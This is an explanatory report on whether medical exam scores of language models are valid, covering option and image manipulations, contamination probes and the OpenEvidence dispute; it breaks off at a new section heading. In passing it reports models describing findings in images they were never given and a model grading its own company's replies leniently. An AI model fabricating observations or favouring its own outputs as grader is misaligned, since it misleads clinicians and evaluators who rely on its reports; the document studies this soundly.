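A score from one of these studies can show how much examination knowledge a named model could produce on a certain date, when someone else had written the question and supplied the options. Recent models can clearly produce a great deal of it on written radiology questions. This is useful evidence for a teacher who wants to know whether a chatbot can explain the physics of ultrasound to residents, provided someone checks its explanations.

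These scores need dates because most of the researchers used public chat interfaces, where a company can change the model without changing its name. To address this, Liu and colleagues included Llama 4 Maverick. Meta has published the model itself, so others can repeat at least that part of the test on the same version. Combining scores from different papers into a trend is also risky. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, list results from four radiology examinations and warn that the percentages are not comparable, because the questions, prompts, models and dates all differ.

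Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on written DXIT questions. A model could score that high because it understands radiology, because it had seen the questions before, or because it is good at eliminating poor distractors. Testing it on more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. To find that out, researchers have to change the questions and see whether the score changes.

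## Experiments that change the options, the wording or the images

Researchers test what a high score depends on by keeping the medical content of a question fixed, changing one other feature and measuring how much the score changes. If the score falls when they change only the order of the options, for example, the model must have relied partly on that order.

The adrenal nodule question from the first section illustrates the main changes. Researchers could delete the four diagnoses and ask the model for a free-text answer, or replace "Lipid-rich adenoma" with "None of the other answers". If the question came with the scan, they could remove the scan or replace it with another patient's.

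Changing the options, wording or images can make a question harder even for someone who knows the medicine well. Naming a diagnosis is harder than recognising it in a list, for doctors as well as for models, so a lower score without the list does not by itself show that a model was relying on a shortcut. The best check would be to give both versions to doctors. Without that comparison, researchers need to rule out other explanations for the lower score one by one.

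### Removing the options

In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, twelve models answered 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets with and without the answer options. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did significantly worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and that of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, fell the most, from 78.8% to 38.8%. The ranking also changed, with MedGemma 27B going from 1.2 points ahead of Mistral Large 3 to 8.6 points behind it when the options were removed.

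Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, by eliminating implausible ones or recognising the right one. Guessing explains some of the drop. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

With $k = 0.509$, this comes to 63%. Blind guessing could therefore account for about 12 of the 31 points, but not the other 19.

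Some questions, such as NBME's "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", have no single answer without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not describe removing such questions. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed them from the same datasets, using GPT-4.1 to decide which questions could stand alone. They kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions but only about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183. If models never got the unsuitable questions right without options, those questions could explain about 22 of the 36 points that the twelve models lost on MedMCQA, but only about one of the 29 points they lost on MedQA.

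The marking may explain more. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, compared each free-text answer with the official one. A veterinarian then reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. Because only 25 rejections were reviewed, up to about 11% of all rejections could still be wrong, which would lower the measured accuracy by five or six points. The veterinarian also saw the official answer and Claude's verdict before responding. The review therefore checks whether an answer matched the key, but is a weak check on whether a different answer was also correct.

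Cocchieri and colleagues used a more generous method and got a very different result. They rewrote the final sentence of each question so that it made sense without options. Their first grader then saw the original options and picked the one closest to the model's answer. If none was close, a second grader judged whether the answer was correct anyway. Three models took part in both studies. The results for two of them were:

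| Accuracy (%) | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with options | Without | Cocchieri and colleagues: with options | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.0 | 56.8 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 64.6 | 69.9 |

The screening, rewriting and marking must account for much of the gap, because the choice of questions cannot explain it. Cocchieri and colleagues used medical questions from MMLU instead of Medbullets, but even if GPT-OSS 120B had answered every MMLU question correctly without options, it would have averaged 75% on MedQA and MedMCQA, compared with 55% in the other study. Marking matters if, for example, a model answers the adrenal question with "a benign adenoma". A grader given only the key, "lipid-rich adenoma", may reject this as too vague, while a grader given all four options will match it to C. The stricter method probably underestimates what models can do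 without options, and the more generous one probably overestimates it.

The models also wrote much less without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal report the tokens (word fragments) that each model processed, including the prompt, and these average about 2,200 per question with the options and 700 without. The reduction was greatest for Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemma models, which processed about a tenth as many tokens without the options. Accuracy also fell furthest for these three models. The researchers suggest that medical models depend more on the options than general ones do. Shorter reasoning could also explain the larger drops in accuracy, and an experiment that kept the amount of reasoning constant could test this.

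### Replacing the correct option

A less drastic test keeps the multiple-choice format but replaces the correct option with a statement that none of the other options is correct. A model that can answer the question without relying on the options should select this statement. Cocchieri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bedi and colleagues, *Fidelity of medical reasoning in large language models*, as one reason to suspect that models instead answer by eliminating options.

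They gave 11 models seven versions of 3,154 questions. Besides the original and the free-response version, there were five changes to the options:

- moving the correct option to the last position
- removing the letters
- using Roman numerals instead of letters
- asking for the three wrong options
- replacing the correct option with "None of the provided options"

The last change lowered accuracy most:

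| Model | Original options | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4% | 29.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 5.9% |

MedGemma 4B scored far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so it must have avoided the "none" option almost every time. That is a bias against the option rather than a lack of medical knowledge, and larger models may have a milder form of it. Replacing the correct answer with "none" can also make the new key debatable, because distractors only have to be worse than the original key. If a question asks for the best first drug and the researchers remove it, the second-best drug may still be a reasonable choice.

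Cocchieri and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on all seven versions of a question. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions but got all seven right on only 58.0% of the questions. The all-seven figure was 54.1% for GPT-OSS 120B and 45.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This figure cannot be higher than a model's score on the hardest version. GPT-5-mini's low consistency mostly reflects its trouble with the "none" option, where it scored 64.1%. The other six versions together lowered its all-seven figure by only six more points.

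None of the seven versions changes the wording of the patient's case. Griot and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer, in which other researchers swapped generic and brand names of drugs. Performance fell by up to 10%. The swap leaves the medicine the same, so this result is easier to interpret than most, although a doctor might also fail to recognise an unfamiliar brand name.

### Four changes to Polish examinations

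Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on examinations for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They collected 38,431 questions, some of them English versions of the Polish ones, and found 26,077 that they could change in one of four ways:

| Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|
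| Each option is a combination of numbered statements, such as "1 and 3" | The model lists every true statement |
| One option refers to others, such as "C and D are correct" | That option is gone, and the model has to choose both C and D |
| The correct option is on the list | "None of the answers is correct" replaces it |
| The question makes sense without its five options | The model answers in its own words |

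The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% after the first three changes. It lost 28 points on the English examinations and 31 on the Polish ones. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67.1% to 22.9%. Lasik and colleagues scored the free-response questions separately, and Qwen3.5-122B again did best, with 63.1%.

Much of this drop could occur even if the model used no shortcut. Suppose a question has four statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right on 66% of questions ($0.9^4$). When the options are combinations of statements, knowing one or two of the statements is often enough to rule out the other options. Blind guessing picks the right answer from five options 20% of the time, but identifies exactly which of four statements are correct only about 7% of the time. The harder version may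 well be closer to practice, because a doctor who checks four drugs for interactions needs to be right about all of them. But the lower score reflects both the loss of helpful options and a stricter marking rule.

MediPhi, a small medical model, gained 3.8 points on the changed Polish questions because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", which was the right answer wherever the researchers had inserted it. They could prevent this by adding the same option to some unchanged questions, where it would be wrong.

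Lasik and colleagues also found that the instructions had a large effect on scores. An earlier version of the benchmark showed models a sample answer to illustrate the format, and models tended to repeat its letter. The team removed the sample and, where possible, restricted models to valid answers. Meditron3-70B's score on the original questions then rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 42.9% to 63.1%. These gains, which don't reflect medical knowledge, are as large as many of the losses from changing the questions.

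DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the answers to the free-response questions. To check that kind of marking, six medical experts reviewed answers from four smaller models. In the 743 usable cases, the experts accepted 30% of the answers, while the grader accepted 36%. If the grader overaccepted the main models' answers at a similar rate, their scores are somewhat too high. The experts also discarded 167 of the 1,200 cases because the question was unclear or invalid, although the researchers had selected questions that should make sense without options.

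### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Griot and colleagues tried to remove medical knowledge from the test altogether. A physician wrote an outline of the Glianorex, an imaginary organ with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the outline into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions from them, in English and French. The models taking the test had no access to the textbooks, yet they averaged 63.8%. Two physicians, who had not seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

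The models must have used clues in the questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the complete questions and 46.5% when given only the options. Its written reasoning sometimes favoured the most specific option or the one that looked most like an examination answer. In other cases it reasoned about a disease of the Glianorex as if it were a real autoimmune disease, which sometimes led to the right answer.

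It is hard to know how far this applies to real examinations, because language models wrote the questions. They could copy the correct answer from a textbook passage but had to invent the distractors, which may have left differences that other models could detect. The physicians rated the questions' quality at nearly 7 out of 7, so any such differences were not obvious to them. One of the question writers, GPT-4 Turbo, was also among the models tested.

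Real questions contain clues too. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed three models only the options of MedQA questions, they chose the correct one 39% to 44% of the time. Memory could have helped because these questions are public, unlike with the Glianorex, where it could not. Still, a model that can use clues when it sees only the options may not depend on them when it can read the whole question. Clues in the options alone cannot explain why the same three models score about 90% on complete questions.

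Griot and colleagues found that models with higher MedQA scores also tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores statistically explaining about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores. They suggest that better scores on medical benchmarks may partly come from better pattern recognition. Better reading and reasoning would also raise both scores, so the correlation cannot establish which is responsible.

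### Removing and swapping images

The best-known image experiments are in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), a preprint of work that later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. They tested six models on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and JAMA. The questions, which do not come from board examinations, combine a short case with images from radiology, dermatology, pathology and other fields. Each model answered them with and without the images.

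Clinicians also picked out 175 NEJM questions that they agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many had almost no text beyond "What is the diagnosis?" The results for the three strongest models were:

| Accuracy (%) | NEJM: with images | Without | JAMA: with images | Without | 175 selected questions: with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
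| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |

GPT-5 scored less than four points lower on JAMA questions without the images, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can interpret images. The same is true of the Japanese radiology boards, where o3 answered two-thirds of the questions correctly without the scans.

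The 175 selected questions each had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. Without the images, GPT-5 got 37.7% right. Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with irrelevant options from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%, the same as guessing. The correct answer was still on the list, so GPT-5 must have been using the original set of options. It may have worked out which diagnosis the distractors were meant to resemble, or recognised the set from its training data. With the images, the same replacement raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because irrelevant distractors are easy to reject.

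A correct answer without the image proves only that the model did not need the image to choose that option. It could have used the patient's age and symptoms, clues in the options, memory or luck. Using the age and symptoms is legitimate, since doctors also expect different diseases in a child and a pensioner before they look at a scan. A model that can answer without the image may still use it when given it. On the 175 selected questions, the images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 29 points, so it was clearly using them. The gain from adding images is better evidence that a model uses them than its total score is.

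Without the image, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the selected questions because it usually declined to answer, which was marked wrong. In practice, refusing to diagnose from a missing scan is the right response. Gu and colleagues found cases where models instead answered correctly and described findings in an image they had never received. A doctor who read such a reply might think the model had examined the scan.

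Replacing the image tests more directly whether a model's answer depends on it. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a distractor, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that models rely on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. With only 40 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The models also chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, so they are very unlikely to have ignored it.

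### Open models on the Spanish residency examination

The Spanish MIR examination determines which specialty and hospital new doctors can choose for their training. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested two open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. They used 171 image questions from 2019 to 2025 and gave each model the correct image, no image or an image from another question:

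| Model | Correct image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

The correct image made no measurable difference to accuracy. For both models, the 95% intervals rule out a benefit of more than about three points. Removing or swapping the images changed between 13% and 20% of the answers, so the models did not ignore them entirely, but about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

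One explanation is that the text of most questions already contained enough information to answer them. Gemma answered 58% of the questions correctly in all three conditions, and MedGemma 56%. But the wrong image should sometimes have misled a model that read images well, lowering its accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the two models got little useful information from the images. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better if they could describe the image first. Clinicians in the Microsoft study identified which questions required an image, but Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did not. A test limited to those questions would measure more fairly how well the models read scans.

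### Repeating the tests on newer models

Many of these models are old. The Glianorex study mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, and all the image results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Those image results cannot show how well the latest models read images.

Some of the text experiments have more recent counterparts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 MedQA questions. The study shuffled the options and, separately, replaced the correct one with "None of the other answers is correct":

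| Model | Original | Options shuffled | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 94% |

Shuffling no longer seems to matter much. On 300 questions, it changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Replacing the correct option still lowered accuracy, but by two to ten points, compared with 24 to 34 points for the three large models in the table from Cocchieri and colleagues. The newer models may be better, but the conditions also differed. Afrasyab warned the models that the right answer might not be listed and let them reason at length, while Cocchieri and colleagues limited the reasoning of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to save money. On MedMCQA, the four newer models still chose a wrong option on 25% to 41% of 200 questions when the correct option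 was replaced.

In another test, Afrasyab deleted the patient's case and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The models chose one of the other options 10% to 20% of the time on MedQA and 86% to 92% of the time on MedMCQA. These choices counted as errors, but most MedMCQA questions have no patient case to delete, so the remaining text was often enough to answer them.

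### Missing information and the choice of grader

Patients and doctors who use a chatbot rarely supply a list of options, and they often leave out something important. Afrasyab's main experiment, published in July 2026, therefore used 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message and checked whether the model's reply contained a question, an acknowledgement of the gap or suitable uncertainty, rather than a confident answer that ignored the gap.

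No answer key can settle which kind of reply a model has given, so the study used language models as graders. At first GPT-5.5 graded everything, including its own replies. Models from Anthropic, xAI and Google then graded the same replies. The table compares GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of the three graders that did not come from the same company as the model being graded:

| Model | Overconfident replies according to GPT-5.5 | According to the other companies' graders |
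|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second by its own grading and third when the other companies' models graded it. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. After allowing for that, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own replies by about 11 percentage points, but with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Across all four models, the tendency to favour replies from the same company was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The ranking from all four graders combined stayed the same when any one of them was removed.

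Two independent clinicians and the physician author also graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians graded 52% and 70% of the replies as appropriate. The four language models graded 66% to 84% as appropriate, and all were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. The two clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50 replies, so even experts differ widely on what counts as safe.

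The deletions caused some of the disagreement. A program had cut the messages, and the author reviewed the 33 different messages behind the 50 replies. Twenty-four stopped in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and seven asked for administrative or rewriting tasks that did not call for medical caution. But the gap between the language models and the human graders was wider on the replies where important clinical information really was missing than on the full set.

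Free-response examination questions raise the same problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal avoided one source of bias because their grader came from Anthropic and none of the models they tested did. The grader could still have been stricter or more lenient than a doctor. Checking this would require doctors to mark a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, judging both whether each answer is medically correct and whether it matches the key.

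## Tests of whether models have already seen the questions

A model can also answer an unaltered question correctly because the question was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, where examination questions are easy to find. MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets are all publicly available, and the Polish examination centre publishes its old papers. Candidates also discuss examinations on forums. When Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected patient cases for *LiveMedBench* from four online communities used by doctors, they had to exclude threads about licensing examinations. Nananukul and Kejriwal deposited their question sets and the models' answers in a public archive, which lets others check the work but also gives web crawlers another copy.

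A copy of the stem without its answer teaches a model little, but a revision website's page with the key and an explanation could teach it both the medicine and the answer to that exact item.

Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on, because most developers do not publish their training data, even when they release the model. Lasik and colleagues found few questions from the Polish final medical examination online and none from the specialist examinations, but a web search shows only what is online now, which may differ from what a developer collected earlier. Researchers therefore look for signs of exposure in the model's replies.

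### Completing a question or filling in an option

The simplest probe cuts a question in half. The researcher gives the model the first part of the adrenal nodule question, names the dataset it comes from and asks for the rest, word for word. A common measure of the match is ROUGE-L,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts in words and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the original says "a smooth homogeneous nodule in the left adrenal gland" and the model writes "a small nodule in the right adrenal gland". They share six words in order, so the score is 12/17, or 0.71, although any model that knows how radiologists write could have produced the phrase. The researcher therefore needs a baseline, usually the same request without the dataset's name.

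Nananukul and Kejriwal tried this with 180 questions and twelve models. The average score was 22.4 out of 100 with the dataset's name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name matched the original almost word for word, compared with four without it. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical fact-checking, reports a similar test in which models reproduced almost none of the missing text. Its developers took this as strong evidence that the models had not seen the benchmark.

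Models often fail to reproduce text they have certainly seen, so failing to recite a question does not show that a model has never seen it. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested models that had received extra training on MedQA's training questions. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a question and looked for runs of 30 tokens that matched the original. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B produced such a run 3.05% of the time after the extra training and 1.70% before it. For Meditron-7B, a medical model, the figure was 3.80%, the same as for its general-purpose baseline model. One version of another model, PMC-LLaMA, reached 18.2%, but when Li and colleagues repeated the training themselves, their version reached only 3.0%. The way a model is trained evidently affects how much it can recite.

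Another test hides one option and asks the model to fill it in. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which GPT-4 restored the hidden option exactly for 57% of questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. An exact match is weaker evidence that the model has seen the question when the option is easy to guess. Many radiologists could supply "pheochromocytoma" if it were hidden from the adrenal question, because it belongs on any short list of adrenal masses.

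Li and colleagues' results show that restoring a hidden answer option exactly can be weak evidence that a model has seen the question. Before extra training on the MedQA questions, gpt-oss-20B restored 14.15% of the hidden options exactly, and afterwards it restored 18.76%. A correct guess was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely after the training. The true difference may be larger, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the original model had already seen MedQA.

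Anyone who can see the probability that a model assigns to each token can run better tests. One test compares the probability of a dataset in its published order with its probability when shuffled. The order of the questions is arbitrary, so a model that consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order has almost certainly trained on the published dataset. Companies that offer only a chat window or a limited programming interface usually don't reveal these probabilities, so the test can't be run on most of the leading models.

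### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorised an examination that took place after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. If it does much worse on these examinations than on earlier ones, one possible reason is contamination, meaning that its training data included the earlier questions.

Yan and colleagues tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from the doctors' forums, and 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training cutoffs. The researchers see this as confirmation that contamination is a widespread risk. But outdated knowledge could also lower scores, since a model trained in 2024 will not know guidelines from 2025. When the researchers supplied relevant medical documents, the models recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge caused at least part of it. The later cases may also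 have been harder.

Human candidates sit these examinations too, so their scores can help show whether a new paper is harder than an old one. Suppose a model's score falls from 92% on an old paper to 85% on a new one, while the candidates' average falls from 70% to 66%. Harder questions could account for about four of the model's seven lost points, if they affect models and people equally. Contamination and outdated knowledge would have to account for the other three.

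Examinations written after a model's release can also show whether a contamination test gives false positives. Lasik and colleagues used a quiz that estimates what share of the questions a model has seen, and concluded that contamination of the Polish examinations was limited. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimates were 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 examination and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 one. Meta released the model in 2024, so the 2026 estimate must be a false positive, and most of the 2015 estimate may be too.

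### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal's main test of memory hides the whole stem. Each model saw only the four options and a hint about the type of examination, and had to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. The researchers did this for 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets, and compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not rebuild:

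| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy with options: rebuilt | Not rebuilt | Accuracy without options: rebuilt | Not rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 68.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 74.0% | 63.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 43.1% | 28.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.0% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 62.9% | 48.4% |

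The strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions. Every model was more accurate on the questions it could rebuild, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. Models that rebuilt more questions also tended to have higher overall accuracy (correlation 0.87). Memorisation would produce these results, but a model that knows more medicine would also be better at guessing a question from its options.

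Differences in difficulty between questions could produce the accuracy gap without any memorisation. Imagine 1,000 questions, half on textbook topics and half on obscure ones. The model gets 95% of the textbook questions and 70% of the obscure ones right, whether or not it can rebuild them. It can rebuild 40% of the textbook questions, because their options suggest a familiar topic, and 10% of the obscure ones:

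| | Rebuilt | Correct | Not rebuilt | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook topics | 200 | 190 | 300 | 285 |
| Obscure topics | 50 | 35 | 450 | 315 |
| Total | 250 | 225 (90%) | 750 | 600 (80%) |

The gap is ten points, even though being able to rebuild a question makes no difference within either group.

The doubling of the gap is also less striking than it looks, because accuracy with the options is close to its maximum, which leaves little room for a difference in percentage points. Comparing odds (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) avoids much of this problem. With the options, the average odds are 88.4/11.6 for rebuilt questions and 81.0/19.0 for the others, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio is also about 1.8 without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal likewise report that the doubling disappears on the odds scale.

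To control for question difficulty, they compared different models on the same question. Models that could reconstruct a given question were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that could not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). This is good evidence that memorisation by only some of the models did not raise their scores, but weaker evidence about memorisation they share. If every developer had trained on the same copy of MedQA, the memorised questions would look easy for all the models, and this comparison could not distinguish them from questions that were easy anyway.

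The rebuilt questions contained little sign of recall. In two independent runs, Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. In both runs, it rated 107 of them as something a model could infer from the options and standard textbook associations, and it found no distinctive detail from the original. However, the models had been instructed not to invent patient details, so the questions had few places where a distinctive detail could have appeared.

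Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity with the questions raises scores slightly but does not account for most of the score, and the arithmetic supports this. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.7 points higher on the 25.9% of questions it could rebuild. Even if memory caused that whole difference, it would add only $0.259 \times 4.7$, or about 1.2 points, to the overall score. For the other models, the figure is between about 0.9 and 1.8 points. These estimates would be upper limits only if models could rebuild every question they had memorised, and the results from Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

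### The dispute over OpenEvidence

Contamination became the subject of a commercial dispute in June 2026, when *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of general models with two specialised tools for doctors. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 multiple-choice examination questions, 500 clinical scenarios and 100 real queries from doctors, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The examination questions came from MedQA and the scenarios from OpenAI's HealthBench.

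The general models scored highest on all three tests. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini led on MedQA with 97.4%, ahead of OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). GPT led on HealthBench with 88.0%, ahead of OpenEvidence (62.6%) and UpToDate (61.3%).

OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Its main objections, quoted by Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*, were that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and their answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, such as a particular email header. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample, could not be reproduced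 by others and lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports Oermann's reply that his team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. The blogger hitdoc notes in *medicine doesnt have a ground truth* that the paper itself warns that MedQA questions may have leaked into training data. The peer reviewers had also worried about the two public benchmarks, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. Three doctors from a panel of twelve ranked the answers to each query without knowing which system had written them. Two outside experts told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the general models' fluent style would have helped them.

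Contamination is a reasonable objection to the MedQA result, but showing that a model recognises some questions does not show how many points it gained from them. OpenEvidence would also need to show that its own system gained less. Gemini led by 7.8 points. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's data, familiarity could account for one or two points, although they tested different models with an imperfect probe. Testing all five systems on a new examination that none could have seen would give much better evidence. If the lead largely disappeared, OpenEvidence would be right about MedQA. About 150 questions would usually be enough to detect a 7.8-point lead, so a single examination paper might do.

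Contamination is a much weaker objection to the third test, because the researchers wrote its queries for the study and have published only samples. But without the full set, nobody else can repeat the test, as UpToDate complained. Spichak describes a later preprint in which doctors preferred OpenEvidence to the general models, but the company had helped to develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the doctors. A group with no ties to either side could settle the matter by collecting new queries, putting all the answers into the same format and having doctors mark them against an agreed standard. The alleged conflict of interest is a separate matter, and judging it would depend on the correspondence between the company and the researchers.

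OpenEvidence has since used MedQA to advertise its own work. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company's new model, Darwin, answered all 660 questions correctly, while three rival models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* repeats the company's claim of a perfect score on a "fully-independent" benchmark. If the keys to these questions were wrong as often as Google's physicians found, a model with a perfect score would have given the same wrong answer as the key about 19 times, a possible sign of memorisation.

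### Keeping questions out of the training data

There are four main ways to test models on questions they are unlikely to have seen, and each makes the results harder for outsiders to check or compare:

| Remedy | Why the questions should be new to models | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Members-only papers | The examining body restricts access | Others need permission to repeat the study |
| Newly sat examinations | They took place after the cutoff | Little, but only until newer models train on them |
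| Hidden test sets | Only the organisers hold the questions | Nobody else can check the questions or the key |
| Dated refreshes | New questions replace old ones on a schedule | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |

Members-only examinations, such as the radiology in-training examination, are probably less exposed than MedQA, but candidates can still post questions they remember. New examinations, such as those held in Spain in January 2026, give better protection because models trained before they were written cannot have seen the questions. Researchers still have to test models soon after the questions are published and check that the models cannot search the web.

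Hidden test sets lose some of their value each time someone uses them. To test a commercial model, the organisers normally have to send their questions to the company's servers. Even if nobody there reads them, a company that is allowed to submit several versions and publish the best score will gain from luck. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, raised a version of this problem in July 2026 after Doximity's rival tool came first on NOHARM, a benchmark of 1,100 clinical cases. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes his complaint that a rigorous study would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for re-tests. Organisers could limit the number of attempts and publish all the results.

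Keeping questions secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Google's physicians could find the wrong answers in MedQA's key only because the questions and answers were public. At least one independent group of doctors needs access to a hidden set's questions, or its errors may never be found.

Keeping a test's questions new takes continuing work. *LiveClin* (2026) replaces its questions twice a year with new ones based on recent case reports, and 239 physicians helped produce the current 6,605. *LiveMedBench* adds cases every week with much less human work because language models select and check them, but two physicians reviewed only 50 of its cases. Both draw on published material, so their questions are new only to models whose training data ends before that material appeared.

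Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend combining a private set with scheduled releases, and reporting separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's cutoff. They also suggest rewriting any new question that several models can rebuild from its options. That would remove some giveaways, but also possibly sound questions on common diseases, whose options any well-informed reader would recognise. A simpler step is to publish each set of questions, with its key, when it goes out of use. Outsiders could then check the old scores without the organisers revealing questions still in use.

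## Item statistics: whether questions work the same way for models and people

Even when new questions rule out memorised answers, a high score could mean something different for a model than for a doctor. Doctors' scores are credible partly because researchers have compared them with patient outcomes.

### What examination scores predict about doctors

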